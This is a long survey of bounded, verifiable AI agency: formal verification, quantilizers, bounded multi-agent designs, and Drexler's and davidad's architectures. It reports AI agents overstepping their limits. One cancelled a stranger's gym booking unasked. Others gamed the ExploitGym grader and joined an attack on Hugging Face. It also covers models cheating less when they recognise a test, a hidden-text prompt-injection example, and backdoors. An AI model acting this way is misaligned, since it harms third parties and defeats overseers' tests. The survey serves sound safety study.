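# Bounded, Verifiable AI Agency as an Approach to Safe Transformative AI

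## The problem and the basic terms

Bounded, verifiable AI agency is an approach to AI safety in which developers restrict what a very capable AI system can do and check its outputs against a precise standard before those outputs take effect. People who are accountable for the standard control it. The approach borrows from the engineering methods used to certify aircraft and nuclear plants. It differs from the usual practice in AI, where developers train a system to behave well and then test whether it does.

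### Agents and their goals

Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals by acting on the world, and it comes in degrees. A thermostat has very little, and a chatbot that answers one question at a time has somewhat more. An AI agent, as the term is now used, receives a goal, works out its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a company's internal software. Transformative AI is AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition depends only on the AI's effects, so either a single system or a large number of narrower ones working together could qualify.

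Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the industry's move from chatbots to agents and several accidents that came with it. In the smallest, an Australian user asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this weakness by removing the first person in the queue, which moved the user up to third. He had not told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to reverse the change, but the agent could not restore the cancelled place.

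Nobody designed the agent to push strangers out of gym classes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a capable system may pursue something its designers did not intend. First, an open-ended task needs a statement of what counts as solving it, and people rarely write one that matches what they meant. "Move me up the list" leaves out a great deal that any human assistant would take for granted. Second, even when the statement is correct, training may not instil the goal it describes. A system that learns from human approval can score well either by doing what people want or by taking control of whatever records the approval.

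An incident at OpenAI in 2026 partly fit this description. The company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents found a way to calculate the codes without breaking in. They expected the automatic grader to reject codes obtained this way, although it checked only whether a code was correct. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate.

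All of this gets worse as AI systems become more capable. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a conflict of interests between people and a much more intelligent system to a chess game between a novice and a grandmaster. The comparison explains why a divergence that makes somebody miss a gym class today could do far more harm once the system is good at getting its way. It doesn't indicate how likely such a conflict is.

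### What tests leave open

Developers mostly look for such divergences by testing, which includes red-teaming, where people try deliberately to provoke bad behaviour. A failed test settles that a fault exists. A long run of passes settles much less, and a little arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the same mix that the system will meet in use. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is

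$$(1-p)^n.$$

A system that fails on one in a thousand inputs will pass a thousand tests about 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs roughly $3/p$ tests without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Being 95% confident of that would take about three million miles without an intervention. If society could tolerate one catastrophe in a billion consequential actions, testers would need about three billion trials without a catastrophe to reach the same confidence.

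The formula also assumes that the system will face the same conditions in use as in testing. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million miles would then no longer reflect real traffic. Powerful AI is likely to change its surroundings even more. Adversaries are a further difficulty because they search for inputs that make the system fail, rather than drawing inputs at random. OpenAI and its testers examined ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, somebody could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

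Better testing helps, as does combining safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one bad input in a thousand and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. But an input that fools one AI-based detector may well fool another. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that evidence for a safety guarantee can be partly empirical, but they claim that tests alone will not support the level of confidence that very capable systems call for.

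Proponents of bounded, verifiable AI agency compare the present state of AI with early bridge-building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as civil engineering developed a deeper theory. Materials and inspection also improved, so these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to theory. But theory did let engineers calculate whether a design would stand before anyone used the bridge, which gave society a numerical safety standard it could require.

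An AI model can recognise a test and act differently during it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each closed-source developer's newest model scored higher than its predecessors.

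A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may not act on the difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that bears on whether models do. Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 was placed in a honeypot, an exercise that tempts a model to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line stating that the exercise belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one exercise, and peralice calls it very tentative.

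Other evidence points to weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting open-weight models' remarks about being tested changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all. A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would in real use, which would bias the test in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute raised this possibility about its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tested the same model, found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only a few days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw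 were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. That seems the right way to read such results, because nobody can correct a new model's test score without knowing the size and direction of the distortion.

### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by a machine, that a system meets a precisely stated property. For example, a function might take a whole number $x$ and return $x \times x$, and the property might be that it never returns a negative number. A tester would run the function on a limited number of inputs, such as a thousand, while a proof can cover every input with two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the function multiplies two non-negative numbers, so the result is not negative. If $x$ is below zero, it multiplies two negative numbers, so the result is positive. Every whole number falls under one of these cases,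 so the property always holds. A checking program then confirms that each step follows from the rules of arithmetic. The record of those steps is a proof certificate, which others can check without trusting whoever produced it.

A proof about a program applies to the running program only if it relies on an accurate description of how that program behaves. The proof in this example concerns whole numbers as mathematicians define them. In the programming language Java, the standard whole-number type uses 32 binary digits and cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647, so squaring 50,000 wraps round to −1,794,967,296. Testing every number from 1 to 1,000 would not reveal the problem. Attempting the proof with an accurate description of Java's arithmetic would reveal it, because the proof would fail until the inputs were limited to the range from −46,340 to 46,340. If the proof used schoolbook arithmetic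 instead, it would be valid, but the running program would still lack the property it proved.

A tester who drew random inputs from the full 32-bit range would find this fault almost at once, because about half of those inputs trigger it. But if a saboteur made the function return −1 for only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, a thousand random tests would have about one chance in 4.3 million of finding the fault, whereas no correct proof of the property could exist.

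A checking procedure is *sound* if everything it approves really has the property being checked, relative to the description it works from. It is *complete* if it approves everything that has the property. Neither is enough alone, since a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that approves every program is complete. Suppose a checker tests whether an expression is never negative using only two rules: the square of a number is never negative, and the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. It will approve $x^2 + 1$ but reject $x^2 - 2x + 1$, which equals $(x-1)^2$ and so is also never negative, because it has no rule for rearranging the expression. This checker is sound but incomplete. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure that always finishes can be both sound and complete when checking arbitrary programs for a property of their input-output behavior that some programs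 have and others lack.

Soundness matters most for safety because an unsound check can approve a dangerous system, whereas an incomplete one rejects some harmless systems, which costs money and reduces usefulness. Testing is unsound if one treats a clean run as approval. A probabilistic guarantee is sound if the true chance of a violation is never higher than the stated bound.

A proof also appeals to people who worry about AI because it does not require them to know why a system might misbehave. Researchers have several competing theories of how training could produce bad goals. One reply in the discussion of davidad's plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, argues that a formal check could rule out the resulting behaviour whichever theory is true, and contrasts this with the "debugging whack-a-mole" of ordinary software work. The reply adds that the behaviour would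 be ruled out only relative to the formal specification. Nobody has a formal specification of "do no harm" comparable to the definition of a negative number.

### The common pattern and the main proposals

The designs differ in detail but share a pattern. Developers first limit the system's information, computation, authority, available actions or operating time, which makes it a *bounded agent*. They then send every consequential output through a *gate*, which releases it only if a check succeeds. The limits make this check easier because there are fewer possible actions to examine. The check needs a *world model*, which describes, ideally in mathematical terms, how outputs affect the surroundings. It also needs a *safety specification*, which states precisely, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* establishes how far an output meets the specification.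 Accountable people decide what the specification contains, because no proof can settle how much risk a society should accept, and they can also stop the system.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed meeting the demand for advanced AI with many task-specific services instead of one general agent. In December 2022 the mathematician David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, sketched the open agency architecture, which separates modelling, planning and acting. Safeguarded AI, his later programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has largely replaced that draft. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for AI systems that carry machine-checkable proofs of safety. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues grouped these and related plans under the name guaranteed safe AI. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and co-workers proposed Scientist AI, a system trained to predict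 truthfully, with no preference about the effects of its predictions. They developed the proposal further in 2026. In September 2026 Lu and Bengio set out an architecture that combines such a predictor with independent verifiers, software controls and human approval.

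## What it means to bound an AI agent

Any limit on an AI system makes it somewhat less useful, and many limits don't make it any safer. For example, halving an assistant's memory could make it useless for long documents but leave it just as able to delete someone's files. Developers therefore need to know which properties make a system an agent and which of those they can remove.

### Three components of agency

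*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The more a system has of all three, the more agentic it is.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can do little except show a number, and a chess-playing robot can do little except move the pieces. A language model connected to the internet has far more affordances, since it can send emails, query databases and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and a more intelligent system chooses better among the actions it has.

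Fornasiere and colleagues describe goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier that only learns accurate probabilities from its observations is not, but it would acquire a preference if its developer gave one class double weight. They say a language model that only learns to predict text also lacks goal-directedness. Developers can easily give such a model goals through reinforcement learning or by wrapping it in software that sets it a task. It will then often behave like an agent, because it imitates text that agents wrote.

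They claim that removing any one component substantially lowers the risk. A highly intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular way. But a useful system has to show its answers to somebody, who may act on them and so affect the world. A system without goals can also do damage by mistake or because a user asked for it. Still, a developer who cannot be sure what goals a system has can at least list what it is able to do. Scientist AI is the group's attempt to keep intelligence high while limiting goals and affordances.

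### Four limits, and harms that need several abilities at once

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) defines an agent as bounded, relative to a given set of goals, if limits on its information, architecture, resources or affordances prevent it from achieving all of those goals perfectly, or make doing so resource-intensive. A calculator is practically perfect at arithmetic but bounded with respect to mathematics as a whole, because it cannot prove theorems. Every real system is bounded in this sense, even the most dangerous one anybody could build, so the definition becomes useful for safety only when a developer deliberately places a constraint between the agent and some harmful outcome.

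The constraint also has to limit something the agent's performance depends on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up the current position in a table of past games and one that calculates ahead. Extra thinking time helps only the second. The first improves only with more games or more memory, so a developer could not hold it back by cutting its thinking time.

They group the limits that matter for safety under four headings, here with an example of each.

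| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the agent can observe or remember | A scheduling agent sees when its user is busy, but not why |
| Computation | How much it can work out before acting | Each request comes with a fixed budget of reasoning |
| Authority | What it may do without approval | The agent drafts a payment, and a person releases it |
| Affordances | Which tools and channels it has at all | The agent has no connection to the internet |

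Drexler also limited his services' operating time by having each finish a set task within a set period. Limits can be hard or soft. A permission system is a hard limit because the agent cannot send a message through a channel it lacks. A penalty for large side effects is a soft limit because it discourages some actions without making any impossible. Soft limits therefore depend on training having instilled them, an assumption that a safety case should ideally avoid.

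The argument for splitting up these abilities is that much harm requires several of them at once. Suppose an assistant can read its user's email, browse the web and send messages. An attacker publishes a web page with hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to find the user's password-reset emails and forward them to the attacker. If the assistant comes across the page while looking for a restaurant, it may well obey, because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The leak requires private data, untrusted content and external communication, a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta".

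A *bounded multi-agent system* divides such work among deliberately limited components and fixes what they may pass to one another. One component handles the private mail, a second browses in a sealed-off environment, and a third sends messages but receives only approved content. The attacker's text may completely fool the browsing component, but that component holds no mail and cannot send anything. It has to request the password resets from the mail component, and a check there can flag the request because a restaurant search shouldn't need them. If the request gets through, the stolen text still has to pass another check before the third component sends it to a stranger's address. With a single agent, everything depended on the model's judgement. Hyland and colleagues argue that the harm now has to cross interfaces, where operators can log, filter or block it.

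This separation is incomplete. The mail component holds private data and also reads untrusted content, since strangers can write to an inbox, so only its inability to send messages protects the user. Some legitimate tasks also require access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages all at once. For example, a user may ask for a reply to a supplier that draws on the supplier's website and the user's own accounts. The user wants that reply to include private information, so the checks have to distinguish a proper disclosure from a leak.

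Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a system can regain through delegation an ability that none of its parts has. Components might also collude. The orchestrator, which divides up tasks and assigns them, is an obvious weak point. If it sees everything and can call every tool, the designers have recreated the original agent at a higher level. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several check one another, and passing critical decisions to people. They leave open whether developers can restrict one ability, such as planning depth, without the agent using others to compensate. Their position paper reports no experiments, and they say the field still needs, among other things, a fair comparison with single models on equal budgets. The conjunction argument seems sound, but how much safety it provides depends on how many serious harms require a combination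 that useful work does not.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

An agent whose actions are restricted can still pursue its goal as hard as possible with the actions that remain. This is risky when the goal is slightly wrong, because the highest-scoring options are often those whose scores are most mistaken. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a design that instead limits how hard the agent pursues its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design.

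The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, $\gamma$, such as how likely a careful person is to take each action. The system ranks actions by its own estimate of their value, keeps the best-ranked fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. To approximate this with $q = 0.01$, the system can draw 10,000 candidate actions from $\gamma$, score them all and choose at random among the best 100. The system imitates the person when $q = 1$, and becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions $\gamma$ allows as $q$ approaches zero.

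Throwing away everything outside the top fraction means scaling up the probabilities of what is left, by a factor of at most $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

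The quantilizer's expected cost is thus at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. This bound is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is, so it covers harms the designer did not foresee. Suppose the careful person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand, even if the system scores the catastrophic action highest. A maximiser with the same scoring would choose that action every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The random pick is very likely fine, whereas somebody who optimised as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones.

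The bound depends on the trusted distribution. If that distribution has a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, the same calculation gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing. Trusted distributions are also hard to obtain. The natural source is a model that imitates people, but an imitator trained on too little data cannot rule out everything a person would refuse to do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for a related method, which penalises a system for drifting away from a trusted policy. Staying close to an ordinary learned imitation amounts to "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which implements "Don't do anything I might never do" and can ask a person for help when it is unsure. Such an imitator may reject every available action, in the extreme case by giving each one a probability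 of zero.

Taylor showed that repetition also weakens the guarantee. Suppose harm comes from a combination of two decisions that the trusted person would make once in a million times. A system that quantilizes each decision separately with $q = 0.01$ can multiply the probability by up to 100 each time, so the bound on harm rises to one in a hundred. If the combination took three decisions, the bound would rise to 1 and guarantee nothing. Quantilizing over whole plans limits the total increase to a factor of 100, but the system then has to choose its entire course in advance.

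*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds another condition. The quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the score may miss harms of any size but cannot miss large benefits. If the score can miss both, the trusted person's harmful actions may be offset by valuable ones whose value the score misses, and the quantilizer can keep the harmful actions while dropping the valuable ones. Plain imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee.

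Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scoring rules. Optimisers gamed all three. One was supposed to make a robot hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, so it leaned and fell over. Another, playing video pinball, trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it would have bounced forever. The quantilizers beat the optimisers on every task but did much less well against plain imitation. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was substantially better than imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving a car out of a valley and at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

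The method also restricts good plans as much as bad ones. If a brilliant plan would occur to the trusted person once in a billion times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose it at most once in ten million. For similar reasons, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a safety measure, expecting a significant loss of performance. It is more favourable to short-horizon training, in which the system never learns from outcomes beyond a set point and so has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-horizon training, combined with an overseer's approval, avoided cheating that took several steps to succeed. For now the quantilizer is most useful as a standard of clarity, because it connects a single adjustable number to a proved limit on harm, and few other bounds on agents offer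 anything similar.

### Limits on effects

People outside a laboratory care about a system's effects, whatever combination of limits produces them. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, defines boundedness in terms of those effects. A developer has to say how large they can be inside and outside the system's intended domain, and how far operators can interrupt them in each case. The system counts as bounded if those answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a system whose limits nobody can justify counts as unbounded even if it later turns out to be weak.

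Interruption works only if effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and if operators who notice them can still prevent the damage. In terms of time,

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{damage}}.$$

The gym-booking agent failed this test on a very small scale. Its user objected at once, but the cancelled place was already gone. Mateusz demands more assurance that a system can be interrupted when its possible effects are larger or less certain.

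One of the essay's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cell cultures. It needs to read the literature, use search tools, and design and correct experiments. It should lack a good understanding of human psychology, because that would help it manipulate people, and it should lack the computer engineering skills to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI program checks that each experiment is safe before it is run. The proposal assumes a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that can deliver the main benefits of superintelligence without being able to cause a catastrophe, but Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists.

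AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a good example of a powerful system with narrow abilities. Mateusz also points to the unevenness of general models such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Such gaps close as models improve, as the essay allows they might, so developers would have to leave abilities out deliberately. That is hardest in what Mateusz calls high-risk domains, such as medical research, where the abilities that bring great benefits are difficult to separate from those that do great damage. The essay rules out automated research on AI safety, except for subtasks that people can reliably check.

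### Measuring agency

A limit is easier to enforce if people can measure what it limits. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the model. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistent the system's preferences are across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking anyone) and goal persistence (how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal after a setback).

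Their method uses *probes*. As a language model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a probe is a simple formula that reads some property off that list. Boddy and Joseph would train one probe per dimension to read how much of it is present, and another to find the direction in which to shift the numbers to change it. For a layer with state $h$, direction $v$ and strength $\alpha$, the adjustment is

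$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

An operator sets a target between −1 and 1 on an "agency slider", and a controller adjusts $\alpha$ until the reading matches the target. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might have low settings for rigidity and independence but a high setting for persistence, so that it stays reliable. Regulators could then require tests at standard settings, insurers could charge more for higher settings, and the law could set a maximum.

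Boddy and Joseph report no experiments. Their main support is work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who used probes to read and adjust what a chatbot inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Persistence over hours of work is very different from a guess at a user's age, and it may not correspond to any single direction. The controller also guarantees only the probe's reading. If a model's persistence showed up somewhere the probe does not measure, the reading would be low while the agent carried on.

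Even a perfect slider would not control an agent's intelligence, which Boddy and Joseph deliberately separate from agency, or its tools, which none of their dimensions covers. Two agents with the same settings could therefore pose very different risks if one writes restaurant reviews and the other has the passwords to a power station. On Fornasiere and colleagues' account, the settings address goal-directedness and some of the agent's independence. A cap on agency would need to be combined with the hard limits on authority and affordances that ordinary software can already enforce.

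### Do tools turn into agents?

The most restrictive bound is to build no agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed *tool AI*, which works out the best action and displays it for a person to carry out, as Google Maps suggests a route for a driver to follow. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the classic argument that such restraint cannot last, which, if correct, is a problem for any approach based on limits.

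Half of the argument is economic. People are slow, so human review limits how much AI can speed up a process. If review takes up a share $h$ of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most $1/h$. A trading system in which people account for half the delay can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Human review may eventually stop helping at all. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings for the programs.

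The other, technical half of the argument is that agents should also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions makes learning more efficient. A system that selects its own training examples can learn more from fewer of them, and a trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps, because an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool.

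Stuart Armstrong had made a related point in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). If an owner asks a tool for the best plan that uses the owner's resources, the most powerful of those resources may be the tool itself, and the best plan could then be to let it act. MIRI answered a similar worry about quantilizers by arguing that handing a decision over to a maximiser would be very unusual under a human distribution of actions, so a quantilizer would avoid it. That answer is weaker now that people routinely delegate work to AI agents, because an imitator trained on their current behaviour would learn to do the same.

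Events have largely confirmed the economic half. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. By mid-2026, Hyland and colleagues could list several shared protocols that connect agents to tools, to one another and to payment systems, along with the personal agent OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network where agents talk to one another with little human oversight. They say multi-agent systems are already in use on an increasing scale, but they give no usage figures.

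The technical half of Branwen's argument weakens the case for bounded designs less than it first appears to. Many of his "actions" take place inside the computation or during training, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to think, or which example to study next. A developer can allow all of these without giving the system the ability to send an email. The short proof shows that a tool cannot outperform the best agent, but it leaves out risk, so it does not show that society should prefer the agent. There is also a case for having large models that only predict do most of the intellectual work, while a thin layer of agent software acts on their output.

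Mateusz accepts that people will want agents and proposes giving them agents with narrow domains, which removes much of the temptation to break the rules. Hyland and colleagues take the same position. Bounded agents then compete with unbounded ones, so Branwen's arithmetic about delay applies directly. If a person has to approve each step and takes as long as the agent does, the bounded agent works at half speed. An automatic check that takes a hundredth as long as the work slows the agent by about 1%. The economic objection is therefore strongest against human approval of every action and weakest where a machine can do the checking.

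Some of the disadvantage will remain even then. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that single agents may do better on work that depends on keeping everything in one context or on a long chain of reasoning, and that the overhead of coordinating components can outweigh the gains from specialisation. For that kind of work, an unbounded agent will probably be the better product, and developers will have little commercial reason to build a bounded one unless customers, insurers or the law provide an incentive.

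## Splitting an agent into parts that can be checked

Bounded multi-agent systems divide an agent's work among limited components and check what passes between them. Eric Drexler's earlier general account of advanced AI used a similar division, in which some systems write plans and others carry them out. Davidad's open agency architecture added a mathematical proof to the handover between the two.

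### Drexler's services and agencies

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems by the tasks they perform for people, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's model, a growing collection of services eventually covers nearly every task, including the development of new services. The collection becomes as general as any single mind could be, although no one service has to be general. A translator, for example, translates better if it knows a great deal about the world, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. Agents are one kind of product the collection can supply. Drexler did not think services were inherently safe, because they could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

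Drexler's open agency model arranges AI systems the way an organisation divides up work. Generative models, such as language models, propose many different plans in response to a request. Other models criticise and compare the plans, people choose one, and task agents carry it out in steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent, whose goals and plans are internal and may in effect be secret. In an agency, goals are given as prompts and plans are written out for others to read, so critics can reject a plan merely because it is poorly explained. He grants that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow work with fast decisions, such as driving. Agencies suit slower projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

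Drexler says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles, so dividing them does not require weaker models. He argues in *Role Architectures* that making a model behave well in all possible circumstances seems difficult, but that a model with a particular role, set inputs and a set range of actions only has to behave acceptably in that role.

### One task, from model to action

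Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), wrote the fullest plain explanation of the open agency architecture, and davidad proofread it. They say he took the name and many of the high-level ideas from Drexler. His goal was a system that could help end the period when somebody might build a catastrophic AI, without creating a worse danger. In 2024 he marked his draft as largely outdated, though he still considers its successor, Safeguarded AI, to be an open agency architecture. That programme has also changed direction, as ARIA explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

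The draft separates three activities: learning how the world works and what people want, planning on that basis, and acting in real time. As evidence that this separation need not make a system less capable, davidad cites MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

Suppose several governments want to protect a city from new airborne viruses by fitting air filters in its public buildings. AI services called modellers first write a formal description of the relevant parts of the world, such as how air moves through a school, how infections spread and how fast factories can make filters. Experts review the description piece by piece, much as programmers review code, and a version-control system records who approved what and which disagreements they left unresolved. Some modellers look for mistakes by generating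 events that the description allows but that people would find very surprising, such as a filter that keeps running after a power cut.

Elicitors are AI services that help people state what they want in the terms of this model. Some generate outcomes that satisfy every wish on the list but that people would hate. For example, the wish that no child catches a virus at school is satisfied if nobody is allowed to leave home. Somebody then has to add a wish that excludes this outcome.

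The planner trains *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action from what the system has observed. It uses trial and error inside the model, with different weightings of the wishes. A verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong, and the planner trains against those as well. The search comes with a formal guarantee that if it finds no failure worse than the stated bound, the model contains none. The governments then bargain over the policies through a formal procedure and vote on whether to use the winner.

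The top-level policy does not fit any filters once it is in use. It makes broad decisions, such as which building comes next, and sets goals for short-lived task policies. One task policy might guide a robot's arm while it tightens a bracket. Kolly and Segerie suggest a lifetime of about a minute for a task policy and a week for the top-level one. A large ensemble of separate programs estimates the state of the world from sensor readings, which makes it harder for any one program to mislead a policy. If the top-level policy malfunctions, the operators can delete it and repeat the process.

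### The four premises

Davidad names four hypotheses and thinks that the plan would work if they are all true.

*Scientific sufficiency* is the hypothesis that AI can learn a purely descriptive model of the world that is accurate enough for the job and that a group of people can fully understand, as they understand existing science. The model would express uncertainty through sets of probability distributions. Davidad's main argument for this hypothesis is that a model of the world is easier to understand than a strategy for acting in it. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best play is far beyond any human. People can therefore discard the parts of a learned model that they don't understand and plan with the rest, but he doubts they could do the same with a learned strategy. According to Kolly and Segerie, he believed that the modelling project would cost less than the Large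 Hadron Collider.

The hypothesis would be false if an adequate model turned out to be too large for experts to review or too slow to compute. Kolly and Segerie note that simulating even one room molecule by molecule is infeasible and that it is unclear how much of nature and civilisation the model has to include. A commenter on their post doubted that anyone could use the method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which they saw as a minimum for useful AI.

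*Deontic sufficiency* concerns what a system may and may not do. Let $\tau$ be a possible course of events in the model, and let each feature $f_i(\tau)$ be zero when $\tau$ fully respects some rule and negative when it breaks it. The requirement is that

$$f_i(\tau) \ge -\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. The hypothesis is that people can find understandable features for which meeting this requirement makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and that some policy can meet it using available technology. Davidad is optimistic because avoiding disaster requires much less than a full theory of human values. He gives the example of protecting someone's hearing, which requires no understanding of music as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. A single course of events that scored near zero on every feature and still ended in catastrophe would show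 that a proposed list was inadequate. The hypothesis itself would fail if every list had such a gap or was too strict for any policy to satisfy.

*Model-checking feasibility* is the hypothesis that a checker can prove high-confidence bounds on a trained policy's performance, and that this will become practical soon enough for a coalition to adopt it. The checker can use AI for speed without trusting it. Suppose the harm from a policy is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is an unknown condition between 0 and 1, and the limit is 0.3. On any interval from $a$ to $b$, the harm is at most $b(1-a)$. For the whole range this bound is 1, which is too high to prove that the policy stays within the limit. If the checker cuts the range into ten equal pieces, the largest bound is 0.3, which completes the proof. An AI can suggest where to cut. A bad suggestion can waste time but can't make a dangerous case pass, because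 the checker calculates the bound on each piece itself.

Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Besides handling the network's size, a proof about a policy has to cover everything that could happen to it according to the world model. When they wrote, model-checking for policies trained by trial and error worked only in simple environments. The hypothesis would be false if checking useful policies remained impractical, or became practical only after somebody had built dangerous AI by other means.

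*Time-bounded optimisation* is the thesis that developers can give even very capable agents deadlines that lead them to avoid lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody can later undo. Davidad is "pretty confident" of it. One method is to make the reward negative for every moment that an agent keeps running after its deadline, so that the highest-scoring behaviour is to stop on time. Davidad describes this as a shutdown timer, as opposed to a shutdown button. The thesis would be false if high-scoring agents with deadlines still caused irreversible changes. They might, because an irreversible step could be the fastest way to finish the job, even though a deadline removes the incentive to stay in control afterwards. The features would have to forbid such steps. Davidad's draft suggested a deadline of some number of decades for the top-level policy, far longer than Kolly and Segerie's week, which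 gives the world model many more chances to go wrong.

### Would a false premise show in time?

Davidad claims that if any of these hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". He is clearly right in several cases. If the checker cannot complete a proof, nobody deploys the policy. If the experts cannot understand the world model, they will notice. If the features are too strict, the planner will find no policy that satisfies them.

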